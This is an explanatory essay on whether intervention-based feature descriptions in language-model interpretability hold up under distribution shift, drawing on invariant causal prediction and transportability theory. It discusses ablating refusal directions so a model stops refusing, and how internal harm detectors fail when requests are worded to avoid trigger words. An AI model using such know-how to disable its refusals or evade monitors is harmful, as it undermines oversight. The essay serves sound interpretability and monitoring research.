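# Do causally grounded feature explanations generalize beyond the data they were fit on?

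## What a feature description claims and how it can fail on new data

A feature description is a short statement, in ordinary language, of what some part of a language model's internal computation represents. A typical description is "requests for help in harming someone." Researchers now produce millions of these descriptions, mostly by having one language model write them about another. They use the descriptions to explain why a model behaved as it did and to build detectors that monitor a model's internal state while people use it. Both uses apply the description to text that nobody examined when writing it. Many researchers expect a description to hold up better on new text if it is based on experiments, in which someone alters a feature and records what changes, rather than on observation alone, but this expectation, though plausible, is contested.

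### Activations, features and the tools that find them

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of often several thousand numbers, called the activation. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a small subspace of it, that researchers take to stand for something. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses the simplest definition, in which a feature with direction $v$ is active at a token to the degree that the activation $h$ lines up with $v$, measured by the inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$.

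A researcher who already knows what to look for can train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier. To train a probe for harm, one records the activations on requests that people have labeled harmful or harmless and fits weights that separate the two groups. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes an encoder that turns the activation $x$ into a long list of feature values, $a = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, and a decoder that reconstructs the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}a + b_{dec}$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most values in $a$ at zero.

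That procedure doesn't name the features, and it doesn't guarantee that they match human concepts, since several different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

Suppose an SAE contains a feature that, on the texts a researcher has looked at, is active when a user asks for help with something harmful, such as poisoning a neighbour's dog, and stays near zero otherwise. This "harm feature" is invented, but it resembles real findings. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a 2024 result on many open models, in which erasing a single direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing requests, and adding that direction caused it to refuse.

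### Writing a description from the inputs

An activation-based description of a feature is written from the inputs that activate it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) followed the usual steps in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model over ten million tokens of general text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they took 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens where it was active, and had a second language model write a label describing what the snippets had in common. For the harm feature, the snippets might come from forum threads about weapons and from dialogue in thrillers.

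The choice of snippets shapes the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the snippets that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but missed much of the feature's weaker activity. Sampling across the whole range of activation strengths gave labels that covered more, but some were too broad to be informative.

To score the label, a language model reads it alongside fresh snippets and must identify which ones activate the feature. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses the same two-call design, with each label based on at most ten strongly activating examples. In a stricter variant, the model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

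Scores of this kind are often AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the calculation in a few lines of code, which form every pair of one positive and one negative case and find the fraction in which the positive scores higher, counting ties as half. Suppose the harm feature takes the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on three harmful requests, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0 on three harmless ones. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, as does a feature that is zero on every request.

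AUROC measures only ranking. Adding 0.6 to all six values leaves it at 0.89, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag every harmless request.

The fresh snippets are new to the language model that wrote the label, but they usually come from the same corpus as the snippets it was written from. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used ten documents to write each label and fifty to check it. A good score on such a check means that the label fits that corpus, but doesn't establish how well it would fit text from elsewhere.

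### Writing a description from the effects

To write an intervention-based description, someone alters the feature and labels it according to how the output changes. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activation. If the harm feature matters for refusal, ablating it should make the model more likely to answer the question about the dog. Patching replaces the feature's value on one input with its value on another. For example, the request about poisoning is run with the feature's value from a request about feeding. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. Adding enough of the harm feature's direction might make the model refuse a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe.

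Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, automate the procedure and call it TokenChange. They run 32 random snippets through the model and record the score it assigns to every possible next token. Then they hold the feature at a high value, run the snippets again, and average the change for each token. A language model writes the label from the tokens whose scores changed most. To check the label, they amplify the feature while the model continues open prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two other features picked at random. A judge model then chooses which set of texts fits the label. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a related check. The experimenter scales the feature up or down or ablates it, and a judge model looks for a matching change in how often the described concept appears.

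The method also works on images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), researchers steer the image-reading part of a model with one feature, give the model an empty image, and ask it to describe the visual concept. They criticize the usual labels, which are based on the images that activate a feature most strongly, as "correlation-based rather than causally grounded".

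The explanation this pipeline produces depends on how strongly the experimenter intervenes and which output they record. A strong enough intervention forces the same output on every prompt, which makes its effect easy to describe but not very informative, so Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at a fixed strength, measured by how far they move the model's predictions. The choice of output matters because different features can have the same effect on one output. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports two directions in chat models, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Steering a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse, so an experimenter who recorded only refusals would give both the same label. But when the experimenter appends a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, steering along the harmfulness direction changes the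 answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly leaves it at "No".

### Observing and intervening

The two pipelines yield different kinds of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with refusal as the example.

On the lowest rung, a researcher gathers prompts, notes whether the model refused each one, and tests whether the activations $h$ at a given layer help predict refusal $y$, meaning that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. A difference doesn't show that the layer produces refusal, because something earlier in the model may cause both the activations and the refusal.

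On the next rung, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary rate of refusal, where $do$ marks an imposed value. An earlier cause can no longer explain the association, because setting $h$ cuts its link to that cause. According to Joshi and colleagues, the result supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that this is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect carries over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

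The top rung concerns questions about single cases, such as which change in the activation would have led to a refusal on a particular prompt where a jailbreak worked. An answer for one prompt does not extend to others without a model of how the parts of the system depend on each other.

Researchers do not always distinguish these rungs in their writing. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments, and their count depends on how one maps verbs such as "encodes" onto the ladder. Still, readers can easily take "this feature encodes harm" as a causal claim when the only evidence is a set of snippets.

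### Three predictions from one label

A feature's label can suggest three different predictions, each of which can fail while the others hold. Someone who reads the label "requests for help in harming someone" may expect the feature to be active on harmful requests and little else. This is a prediction about activity, $p(z \mid x)$, where $z$ is the feature's value and $x$ is the input. The same reader may expect that increasing the feature's value will make the model treat innocent requests as harmful. This is a prediction about the effect of intervening on the feature, $p(y \mid do(z))$, where $y$ is the model's behaviour. Someone building a detector may expect the model to refuse whenever the feature is active without intervention, which is a prediction about behaviour given the feature's value, $p(y \mid z)$.

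A feature's activity can fit its label even when its effect does not. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, that is strongly active on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it produces no text about anything primary, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a subtler case, a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. The two concepts are related, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", but the second would be hard to guess from the first.

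Such mismatches are common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes. They kept the 215 features in Gemma 2 2B for which both descriptions passed their tests. For 70.7 percent of these features, the two descriptions did not express the same concept. Most of these pairs were still related. For example, one feature is active on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". Liu and colleagues could find no connection for about 7 percent of the 215 features, such as one that is active on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". The 70.7 percent therefore measures how often one kind of description cannot replace the other, and is not an error rate.

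The reverse failure also occurs, where a label fits a feature's effect on the output but not the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A language model using the feature's label sorted active from inactive snippets little better than chance. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* gives an example closer to the harm feature. On a prompt about hugging, the feature that most influenced whether the model refused was labeled "sexual content". It affected refusal much as its label would suggest, but it was active on a nonsexual request.

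A detector most needs the prediction about behaviour to hold, but that prediction can fail even when the signal is active in the right places. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B twenty unsafe clinical requests and twenty benign ones. They used a tool to turn the model's activations into sentences, and a judge model marked where those sentences expressed a safety concern. While Gemma was still processing the request, the sentences expressed concern for 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it later refused, all six that it went on to answer, and none of the benign ones. The sample is small and the unsafe requests were blatant, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a similar pattern. At the last token of the instruction, the internal representations of harmful requests that the model accepted were still close to those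 of harmful requests it refused.

A feature can also predict behaviour well without influencing it. For example, an earlier computation might trigger refusal and also activate the harm feature, which no later layer uses. The feature would then predict refusal very well, but ablating it would not change the model's behaviour.

A feature description may correctly predict one effect of changing the feature but miss others. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features behind refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, as hoped, but also lowered its performance across several benchmarks, which a label about refusal would give no reason to expect.

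### Three ways the data can change

All these failures can occur on the data that produced the label, and new data add more. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a description or detector and the data it is applied to. An environment is any one source or condition of data, such as a web corpus or the traffic of a medical chatbot. Three kinds of shift matter for features.

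The simplest way new data can differ is in how common each input is. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the basic form, covariate shift, as a change from $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ to $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a version called attribute imbalance, in which an attribute is rare in training but more common later, and the extreme case in which the attribute is absent from training. A label for the harm feature based on English forum posts may not cover harmful requests in Swahili or in computer code.

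Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the features in one large dictionary were never active in their ten million tokens, but only 1 percent were never active on a second corpus closer to the dictionary's training data. The first sample lacked the text that activates the other features. Intervention-based descriptions also depend on the data they were fit on. For example, the 32 random snippets used to produce a TokenChange label will seldom include a jailbreak.

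A harder case is a change in what the feature co-occurs with. An association that holds in the fitting data but not in other environments is a spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues describe this as an attribute being much more frequent alongside one label than it would otherwise be in the training data, but not in the test data. Suppose that the harm feature responds to violent words, not to harmful purposes. In the fitting corpus, 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones contain violent words, so a detector that checks whether the feature is on gets an AUROC of 0.90. In an environment where half the requests of each sort contain such words, its AUROC falls to 0.50. If the harmless requests came from crime novelists and the harmful ones from poisoners who choose their words carefully, the proportions might reverse, and the AUROC would be 0.10.

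The feature responded to the same words in the same way throughout, but the label failed. Held-out snippets from the first corpus would have given the label a score of about 0.90 again, because the words and the purpose mostly go together there. The evidence against the label was in the exceptions, the harmful requests without violent words and the harmless ones with them. A researcher who looked only at the score would have missed this evidence.

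Finally, developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a narrower task, but keep the dictionary and labels they made for the earlier version. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of the small model Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared activations on the same texts before and after. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction. The feature values that an unchanged SAE computed from them changed much more, with similarity falling to 0.557 in a late layer after training on logical inference. One likely reason is that this SAE sets any value below a threshold to zero, so a small change in the activation's direction can switch a feature on or off.

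A fall to 0.557 means that the features were active in different places or to different degrees, which does not by itself make their labels false. Some signals also remain stable. The conference abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their internal signal of harmfulness. In such a model, the prediction about when the feature is active would still hold, but the prediction that the model refuses when it is active would fail.

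Researchers disagree about what protects a description against these changes. Some argue that causes stay predictive of their effects when the data change, so a description based on interventions should stay accurate longer than one based on correlations. Others argue that an intervention measures an effect on particular prompts, so its result can be trusted only for similar prompts. A third group argues that the variety of the data behind a description matters more than whether anyone intervened.

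## The view that causes stay predictive when the data change

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea that causes stay predictive to the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Haavelmo recognized in 1943 that when the predictors are causes, their relation to the outcome stays the same across environments, a property now called invariance. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reasoned that if causes produce invariant relations, then searching for invariant relations should help to find causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, is the strongest form of the view because it comes with a guarantee and a precise list of the conditions the guarantee depends on.

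### From invariance to causes

Suppose a researcher wants to predict a target $Y$ and has measured several candidate predictors in several environments. Some of the predictors are direct causes of $Y$, meaning that they influence it without going through another measured variable. If the direct causes and random noise produce $Y$ in the same way in every environment, then the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes must also be the same in every environment, even if the causes themselves take very different values.

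Peters and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis that one can test for any set $S$ of predictors. In the linear version, $S$ is invariant if a single list of coefficients $\gamma$, with zeros for every predictor outside $S$, satisfies

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

in every environment $e$, where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ always has the same distribution and is independent of the predictors in $S$. The full set of direct causes, $S^*$, passes. A set that leaves out some of the direct causes, or replaces them with indirect ones, may fail.

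The researcher tests every possible set of predictors, including the empty one. In the faster of two versions, the researcher fits one regression per set to the pooled data and checks whether the leftover errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. If they differ by more than chance would explain, at a significance level $\alpha$ such as 0.05, the researcher rejects the set. The final answer, $\hat{S}$, is the intersection of the accepted sets.

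The guarantee is that

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

so with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the answer contains nothing except direct causes. The proof is short. If $S^*$ is among the accepted sets, no predictor outside $S^*$ can survive the intersection. Since $S^*$ really is invariant, a valid test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. The researcher may run thousands of tests, but the guarantee depends on only one of them.

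A chain of three variables shows the method at work. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$ and $Y$ cause $X_2$, with

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}.$$

In the first environment, $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 1, and the noise in $X_2$ has variance 0.5. In the second, the variance of $X_1$ rises to 4 and nothing else changes. With plenty of data, the four possible sets fare as follows:

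| Set | First environment | Second environment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | variance of $Y$ is 2 | variance of $Y$ is 5 | rejected |
| $X_2$ | slope 0.80 | slope 0.91 | rejected |
| $X_1$ | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 1 | accepted |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | slopes 1/3 and 2/3, error 1/3 | slopes 1/3 and 2/3, error 1/3 | accepted |

The two accepted sets have only $X_1$ in common, so the method correctly returns $X_1$.

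Peters and colleagues also tried the method on yeast, where experiments could check the answers. They had activity levels for 6,170 genes, from 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other, and they didn't use the deletions that would check a prediction to make that prediction. The method predicted eight pairs in which one gene influences another, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2 percent of the time, and none of the four other methods got more than two of its top eight right. The result depended on the settings, and a looser requirement on how well the model had to fit gave 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. This is good evidence that invariance can reveal causes, but the test doesn't measure how well those causes predict in a new environment.

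### What happens when an assumption fails

The guarantee assumes that no environment acts directly on the target. If the second environment also raised the variance of the noise in $Y$ from 1 to 3, the errors from predicting $Y$ with $X_1$ would differ between environments, and the researcher would reject the correct set. Bühlmann explains that every other set also fails, given enough data and faithfulness, a condition that excludes influences that happen to cancel exactly. The answer is then empty, which is uninformative but not false. Peters and colleagues describe a partial remedy when only a few environments affect the target, which is to accept a set if it is invariant in all but a fixed number of environments.

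The method also assumes that no unmeasured variable (a hidden confounder) influences both the target and its measured causes. Suppose that a hidden $H$ with variance 1 adds to both $X_1$ and $Y$, so that $Y = X_1 + H + \text{noise}$. If the rest of $X_1$ also has variance 1, regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a slope of 1.5. In an environment where the rest of $X_1$ has variance 9, the slope falls to 1.1. The best prediction from $X_1$ changes even though its true effect is 1 in both environments. The guarantee is weaker in such cases because, given faithfulness, the method still returns only variables that influence $Y$, but some may do so indirectly. Peters and colleagues construct a graph in which the method returns an indirect cause and misses the direct one.

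Some kinds of invariance hold even with a hidden confounder. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) compares several definitions of invariance for linear models. With hidden confounding, the distribution of the target given its causes can change between environments, and so can the best-fitting coefficients. The average error when predicting with the true causal coefficients stays the same, provided that no environment acts on the target. In the example above, a researcher who knew that the effect was 1 would have an error of 2 in both environments, but an ordinary regression wouldn't find that coefficient.

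The environments must also differ enough, and in the right variables. With only one environment, the empty set always passes, so the method identifies no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, intervening separately on every variable other than the target is enough to identify all the direct causes. For some causal structures, one intervention on a well-placed cause is enough.

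Interventions on effects of the target are much less useful. If the two environments in the chain differ only in the noise in $X_2$, the distribution of $Y$ does not change. The empty set passes, so the method returns no variables. The researcher learns that $X_2$ is not a cause but does not confirm that $X_1$ is one.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a more misleading example with the same chain in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. In the first environment, $X_2$ equals half of $Y$ plus noise, and in the second it equals twice $Y$ plus noise. They choose the variances so that the slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is 0.4 in both. A researcher who compared only slopes would conclude that the effect was as invariant as the cause, but the variance of the prediction errors differs, at 0.8 in the first environment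 and 0.2 in the second.

Most of these failures lead to an empty or incomplete answer, and seldom to a false one. This makes the method trustworthy, but users will often get no answer.

### The cost of the search

With $p$ candidate predictors there are $2^p$ sets to test, so thirteen predictors give a manageable 8,192. For larger problems, Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets and first using ordinary regression to discard unpromising predictors, which is safe only if the regression keeps the true causes. In the yeast study they kept ten candidates for each gene and tested sets of up to three, which gives at most 176 sets per gene.

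Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard, even in the simplest version of the problem, with two environments, linear relations and exact knowledge of every covariance. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works in general.

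The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a prediction problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms. Each clause can be satisfied in seven ways, and the proof represents each way with a predictor. It then sets the covariances in the second environment so that a set of predictors is invariant only if it contains one predictor for each clause and no two of them represent contradictory values. Finding an invariant set would therefore solve the puzzle.

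The problem stays hard even when there is at most one invariant solution, so the difficulty does not come from choosing among many. It also stays hard when a close approximation would do. More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes the covariances are known exactly.

These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be much easier. If the true causes are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, one can examine each predictor alone and keep those whose slope never changes. Features in a language model will often violate that condition because many respond to the same texts. There are also a great many features to search. One dictionary that Paulo and colleagues labeled has about 131,000, so an exhaustive search of sets of three or fewer would cover roughly 375 trillion sets.

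Interpretability researchers can avoid the search by altering a feature and observing what happens, which economists usually can't do. This can show that one feature has an effect without testing any sets. It doesn't show that the researcher has found all the causes, which invariance requires.

### When the causal predictor is worth having

Finding the causes is useful for prediction only if they predict better than the alternatives. Bühlmann states the main result in favour of causes for linear models:

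$$\arg\min_b \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\left[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\right] = \text{the causal coefficients}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every environment, however extreme, that does not directly alter the target or its relation to its causes. The worst-case error of a choice of coefficients $b$ is its largest prediction error across these environments. The causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case error.

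Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, proved a related result that is not limited to linear models. They compared predictors that use only the target's direct causes with predictors that may use any available feature, and derived an upper bound on how much each one's error can grow in a new environment. In the worst case, the bound for causal predictors is no higher than the bound for the others. The theorem requires that the causes keep the same relation to the target, and that any input that can occur in the new environment could also have occurred in the old one. They note that a predictor that uses all the features can still have lower error on the original data.

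The chain from $X_1$ to $Y$ to $X_2$ shows how large a change has to be before the causal predictor has the lower error. In the first environment, where $X_1$ has variance 1 and the noise in $X_2$ has variance 0.5, the best prediction of $Y$ from its effect, $X_2$, is $0.8X_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.4. Predicting from the cause, $X_1$, has an error of 1.0, because $X_1$ carries no information about the noise in $Y$, whereas $X_2$ does. A researcher with data from this environment alone would be right to choose the effect.

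Now let the variance of the noise in $X_2$ change to some other value $v$ while the researcher keeps the old rule. The error of the rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - 0.8X_2)^2\right] = 0.04 \times 2 + 0.64v = 0.08 + 0.64v.$$

At $v = 6$ this error is 3.92, nearly ten times the original, while the error from $X_1$ is still 1.0. The two errors are equal at $v = 1.44$, so the noise has to almost triple before the cause is the better predictor.

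The researcher could also use both variables. The best combination in the first environment is $\tfrac{1}{3}X_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}X_2$. A more cautious researcher, who expects $v$ to be at most 6, would minimize the error at $v = 6$ and use $\tfrac{6}{7}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{7}X_2$.

| Prediction of $Y$ | Error at $v=0.5$ | Error at $v=1.44$ | Error at $v=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
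| $0.8X_2$ | 0.40 | 1.00 | 3.92 |
| $\tfrac{1}{3}X_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}X_2$ | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.78 |
| $\tfrac{6}{7}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{7}X_2$ | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The cautious combination beats the purely causal predictor even at $v = 6$. The same is true for any limit on $v$, because putting a little weight on the effect always helps when the limit is known. As the limit rises, the weight on $X_2$ shrinks towards zero. The causal predictor is best only when there is no limit, which is why the set $\mathcal{F}$ in Bühlmann's result has to include arbitrarily strong changes.

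Some statistical methods fall between ordinary prediction and strict invariance. Bühlmann describes anchor regression, in which the user decides in advance how strong a shift to guard against. The method then minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to that strength, in the directions in which the observed environments already vary. Gu and colleagues propose an estimator that penalizes a predictor more heavily the more its relation to the target varies between environments. They motivate it with a classifier that tells cows from camels. In one environment, 95 percent of the animals stand on the expected background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and in another, 70 percent do. A strictly invariant method ignores the background because the percentage varies. This is sensible if a future environment might reverse the pattern, but it wastes information if more than half of the animals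 will always stand on the expected background.

The result also depends on the way the target is generated staying the same. If the variance of the noise in $Y$, rather than in $X_2$, triples in the first environment, the error from $X_1$ rises from 1.0 to 3.0. The error from $0.8X_2$ rises only from 0.40 to 0.48, because $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and so reflects changes in $Y$ that the known causes don't capture.

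The case for causal predictors is therefore strongest when changes may be large and unpredictable, when they affect the predictors but not the target, and when a single bad failure matters more than average accuracy. People trying to evade a detector might well produce such changes. When changes are modest, a causal predictor can easily do worse than a non-causal one.

### How the argument entered interpretability

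Paulo and colleagues give two reasons to describe some features by their effects on the output. First, the effects can be simpler to describe than the inputs. Second, causal evidence is useful for steering a model, and earlier work had argued that such evidence "is more robust to distribution shifts". They support the claim about robustness by citing Bühlmann's lecture and a 2012 paper by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues.

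Bühlmann's result is narrower than the claim it is cited to support. It concerns a numerical predictor that uses all the direct causes of a target. Paulo and colleagues apply it to a sentence about one feature, which a language model wrote after reading text produced under an intervention. They tested whether such sentences match the effects of interventions, but not whether they still match when the prompts come from a different source. Their score for an intervention is an average over one distribution of prompts. The statistical theory makes it reasonable to expect intervention-based descriptions to generalize well to new data, but this expectation rests on an analogy that still has to be worked out.

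### What must be true of the network

The natural target is the model's own behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request. The candidate causes are then the activations at some layer, and the rest of the network turns them into behaviour. A language model suits the theory better than yeast or an economy in one respect, because its weights are fixed while people use it. If two prompts produce the same activations at every token position, the probability of refusal is the same for both, wherever they came from. Invariance therefore holds exactly for the complete activations and needs no testing.

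A description of one feature covers only a small part of those activations. The rest also influences refusal, and it comes from the same prompt as the feature, so the two will usually be correlated. This makes the rest a hidden confounder when someone predicts refusal from the harm feature alone. It includes the part of each activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which can affect behaviour without appearing in any feature.

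Setting the feature's value by hand removes the confounding, but in Joshi and colleagues' formalization, a patching experiment identifies only an average effect over the prompts tested. That average carries over to new prompts if the feature's effect doesn't depend on the other activations, or if whatever modifies the effect is equally common in the new data. The effect is always the same in a linear model, but a language model is not linear, and the harm feature might trigger refusal in a plain question but not in fiction. A description that included this exception would be closer to a full list of causes, and so closer to what the theorem covers.

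In this setting, an environment is a source of prompts given to a model whose weights stay the same. An environment doesn't have to involve an experiment. In another example, Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American school pupils into two environments by whether they lived more than ten miles from a four-year college. Prompts run with a feature ablated also form an environment, much like the yeast strains with a missing gene.

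Other changes act on the target itself, which the theory does not allow. Fine-tuning the later layers changes how activations lead to refusal, and so does changing how randomly the model picks its next token. Whether the theory allows a new system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, depends on which activations the researcher recorded. If the candidate causes include the activations at every position, the system prompt acts through them, which is allowed. If they include only the last position, the system prompt can also influence later tokens without acting through any measured variable.

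The theory also assumes that its variables are already defined, as genes are, whereas different dictionaries can divide the same activations into different features. Joshi and colleagues point out that separating concepts may require more varied data. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, a method that learns from those changes cannot recover them as separate features. Similarly, a "harm feature" learned from text in which harmful purposes and violent words nearly always occur together could be a blend of both. Intervening on it would then have a real effect, but the label would be wrong about which concept caused it.

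The choice of target also affects which descriptions count as causal. If the target is the feature's own activity, its causes are properties of the text, so an activation-based description can also be a causal claim, and researchers can test it for invariance without altering the model. The earlier harm feature that responds to violent words does so in every corpus, but how often it is active on harmful requests varies between corpora. By comparing corpora, researchers would therefore reject the label "harmful purpose" and keep "violent words". If the target is instead whether the user means harm, the feature is an effect of the target, like $X_2$ in the chain, and the theorem about causes doesn't apply to it.

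The guarantee of invariant causal prediction depends on comparing environments, which the usual pipelines for intervention-based descriptions don't do. A researcher could start to add this comparison by repeating the same intervention on prompts from several sources.

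## The view that intervention results hold only near the prompts they were measured on

An intervention result is usually an average over the prompts tested. If ablating the harm feature cuts refusals by 55 percentage points on one set of prompts, the effect on another set could be quite different. On this view, a description based on interventions holds only for prompts like those tested, unless someone can give a reason to expect the same effect on others.

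Medicine and the social sciences have the same problem when they generalize from trials. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out the conditions under which a researcher may transfer a result. They complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats to generalization and rarely stated these conditions.

### When an experimental effect carries over

Transportability is the property that a causal effect in a new population can be computed from an experiment in an old one plus observations of the new. Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment $x$ on an outcome $y$ in each age group $z$. New York has an older population, and nobody has run the trial there. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the researcher only needs to reweight the results by the ages of New Yorkers:

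$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The star marks New York. The first factor in the sum comes from the trial, and the second could come from a census.

Pearl and Bareinboim make the assumption explicit with a selection diagram. An ordinary causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. A selection diagram adds a node $S$, with an arrow into every variable that may be generated differently in the two populations. In this example, $S$ points to age. The absence of an arrow from $S$ to the outcome encodes the assumption that treatment and age produce the outcome in the same way in both cities.

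The formula is valid if the researcher has measured variables $Z$ that the treatment does not affect and that satisfy

$$Y \perp S \mid Z, X$$

in the diagram with all arrows into $X$ removed, since the experimenter now sets $X$. In words, once we know someone's treatment and age, learning which city they live in tells us nothing more about their outcome. Other formulas cover some cases where this condition fails, and a general procedure finds a formula whenever one exists.

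The same data can require different formulas, depending on why two populations differ. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency tends to rise with age but has no effect on the outcome, and it differs between the two cities. If New Yorkers learn languages younger and the age distributions are identical, the effect measured in Los Angeles applies unchanged in New York. The effect may well differ if the cause is instead that New Yorkers are older. Nobody measured age, so the researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right. They need some outside knowledge of how the difference arose.

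### A refusal experiment in two kinds of traffic

The theory applies directly to a feature experiment if we treat each source of prompts as a population. Suppose a researcher ablates the harm feature and finds that refusals fall by 60 points on direct requests and by 10 points on role-play, where the user asks the model to play a character. The experiment used 90 percent direct requests, so the average effect was

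$$0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 10 = 55 \text{ points}.$$

The company then releases the model on a storytelling site, where only 30 percent of harmful requests are direct. If the effect within each type of prompt stays the same, the new average is

$$0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times 10 = 25 \text{ points}.$$

The model and the effect on each kind of prompt are unchanged, but a description such as "removing this feature removes most refusals" was roughly right for the first set of prompts and is wrong for the second. The researcher could have predicted this without a second experiment by counting how many requests of each type the new site receives.

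Results can validly be reweighted by prompt type, because ablation cannot change a prompt the user has already written. Reweighting by the value of a feature in a later layer would not be valid, since the ablation might change that value.

Now suppose that direct requests come in two forms. Some users state their purpose plainly, and others use coded wording. The researcher did not record this difference, but it matters a great deal to the effect of ablation:

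| Type of prompt | Fall in refusals | Share in the experiment | Share on the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, plainly worded | 70 points | 72% | 6% |
| Direct, coded wording | 20 points | 18% | 24% |
| Role-play | 10 points | 10% | 70% |
| Average effect | | 55 points | 16 points |

In the experiment, the average effect on direct requests was 60 points, as before. On the new site it is only 30, because most direct requests there use coded wording. The formula with two prompt types still predicts an overall effect of 25 points, but the true figure is 16. Like language proficiency, the "direct request" category is a stand-in for the variable that modifies the effect, which here is whether the wording is coded.

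A researcher who had recorded the wording could apply the formula to all three types and get the right answer. But if the new site attracts requests written in computer code, and the experiment included none, the researcher has no measured effect to reweight. If the company fine-tunes the later layers, the selection diagram needs an arrow from $S$ to refusal itself, and reweighting the prompts will not correct for that.

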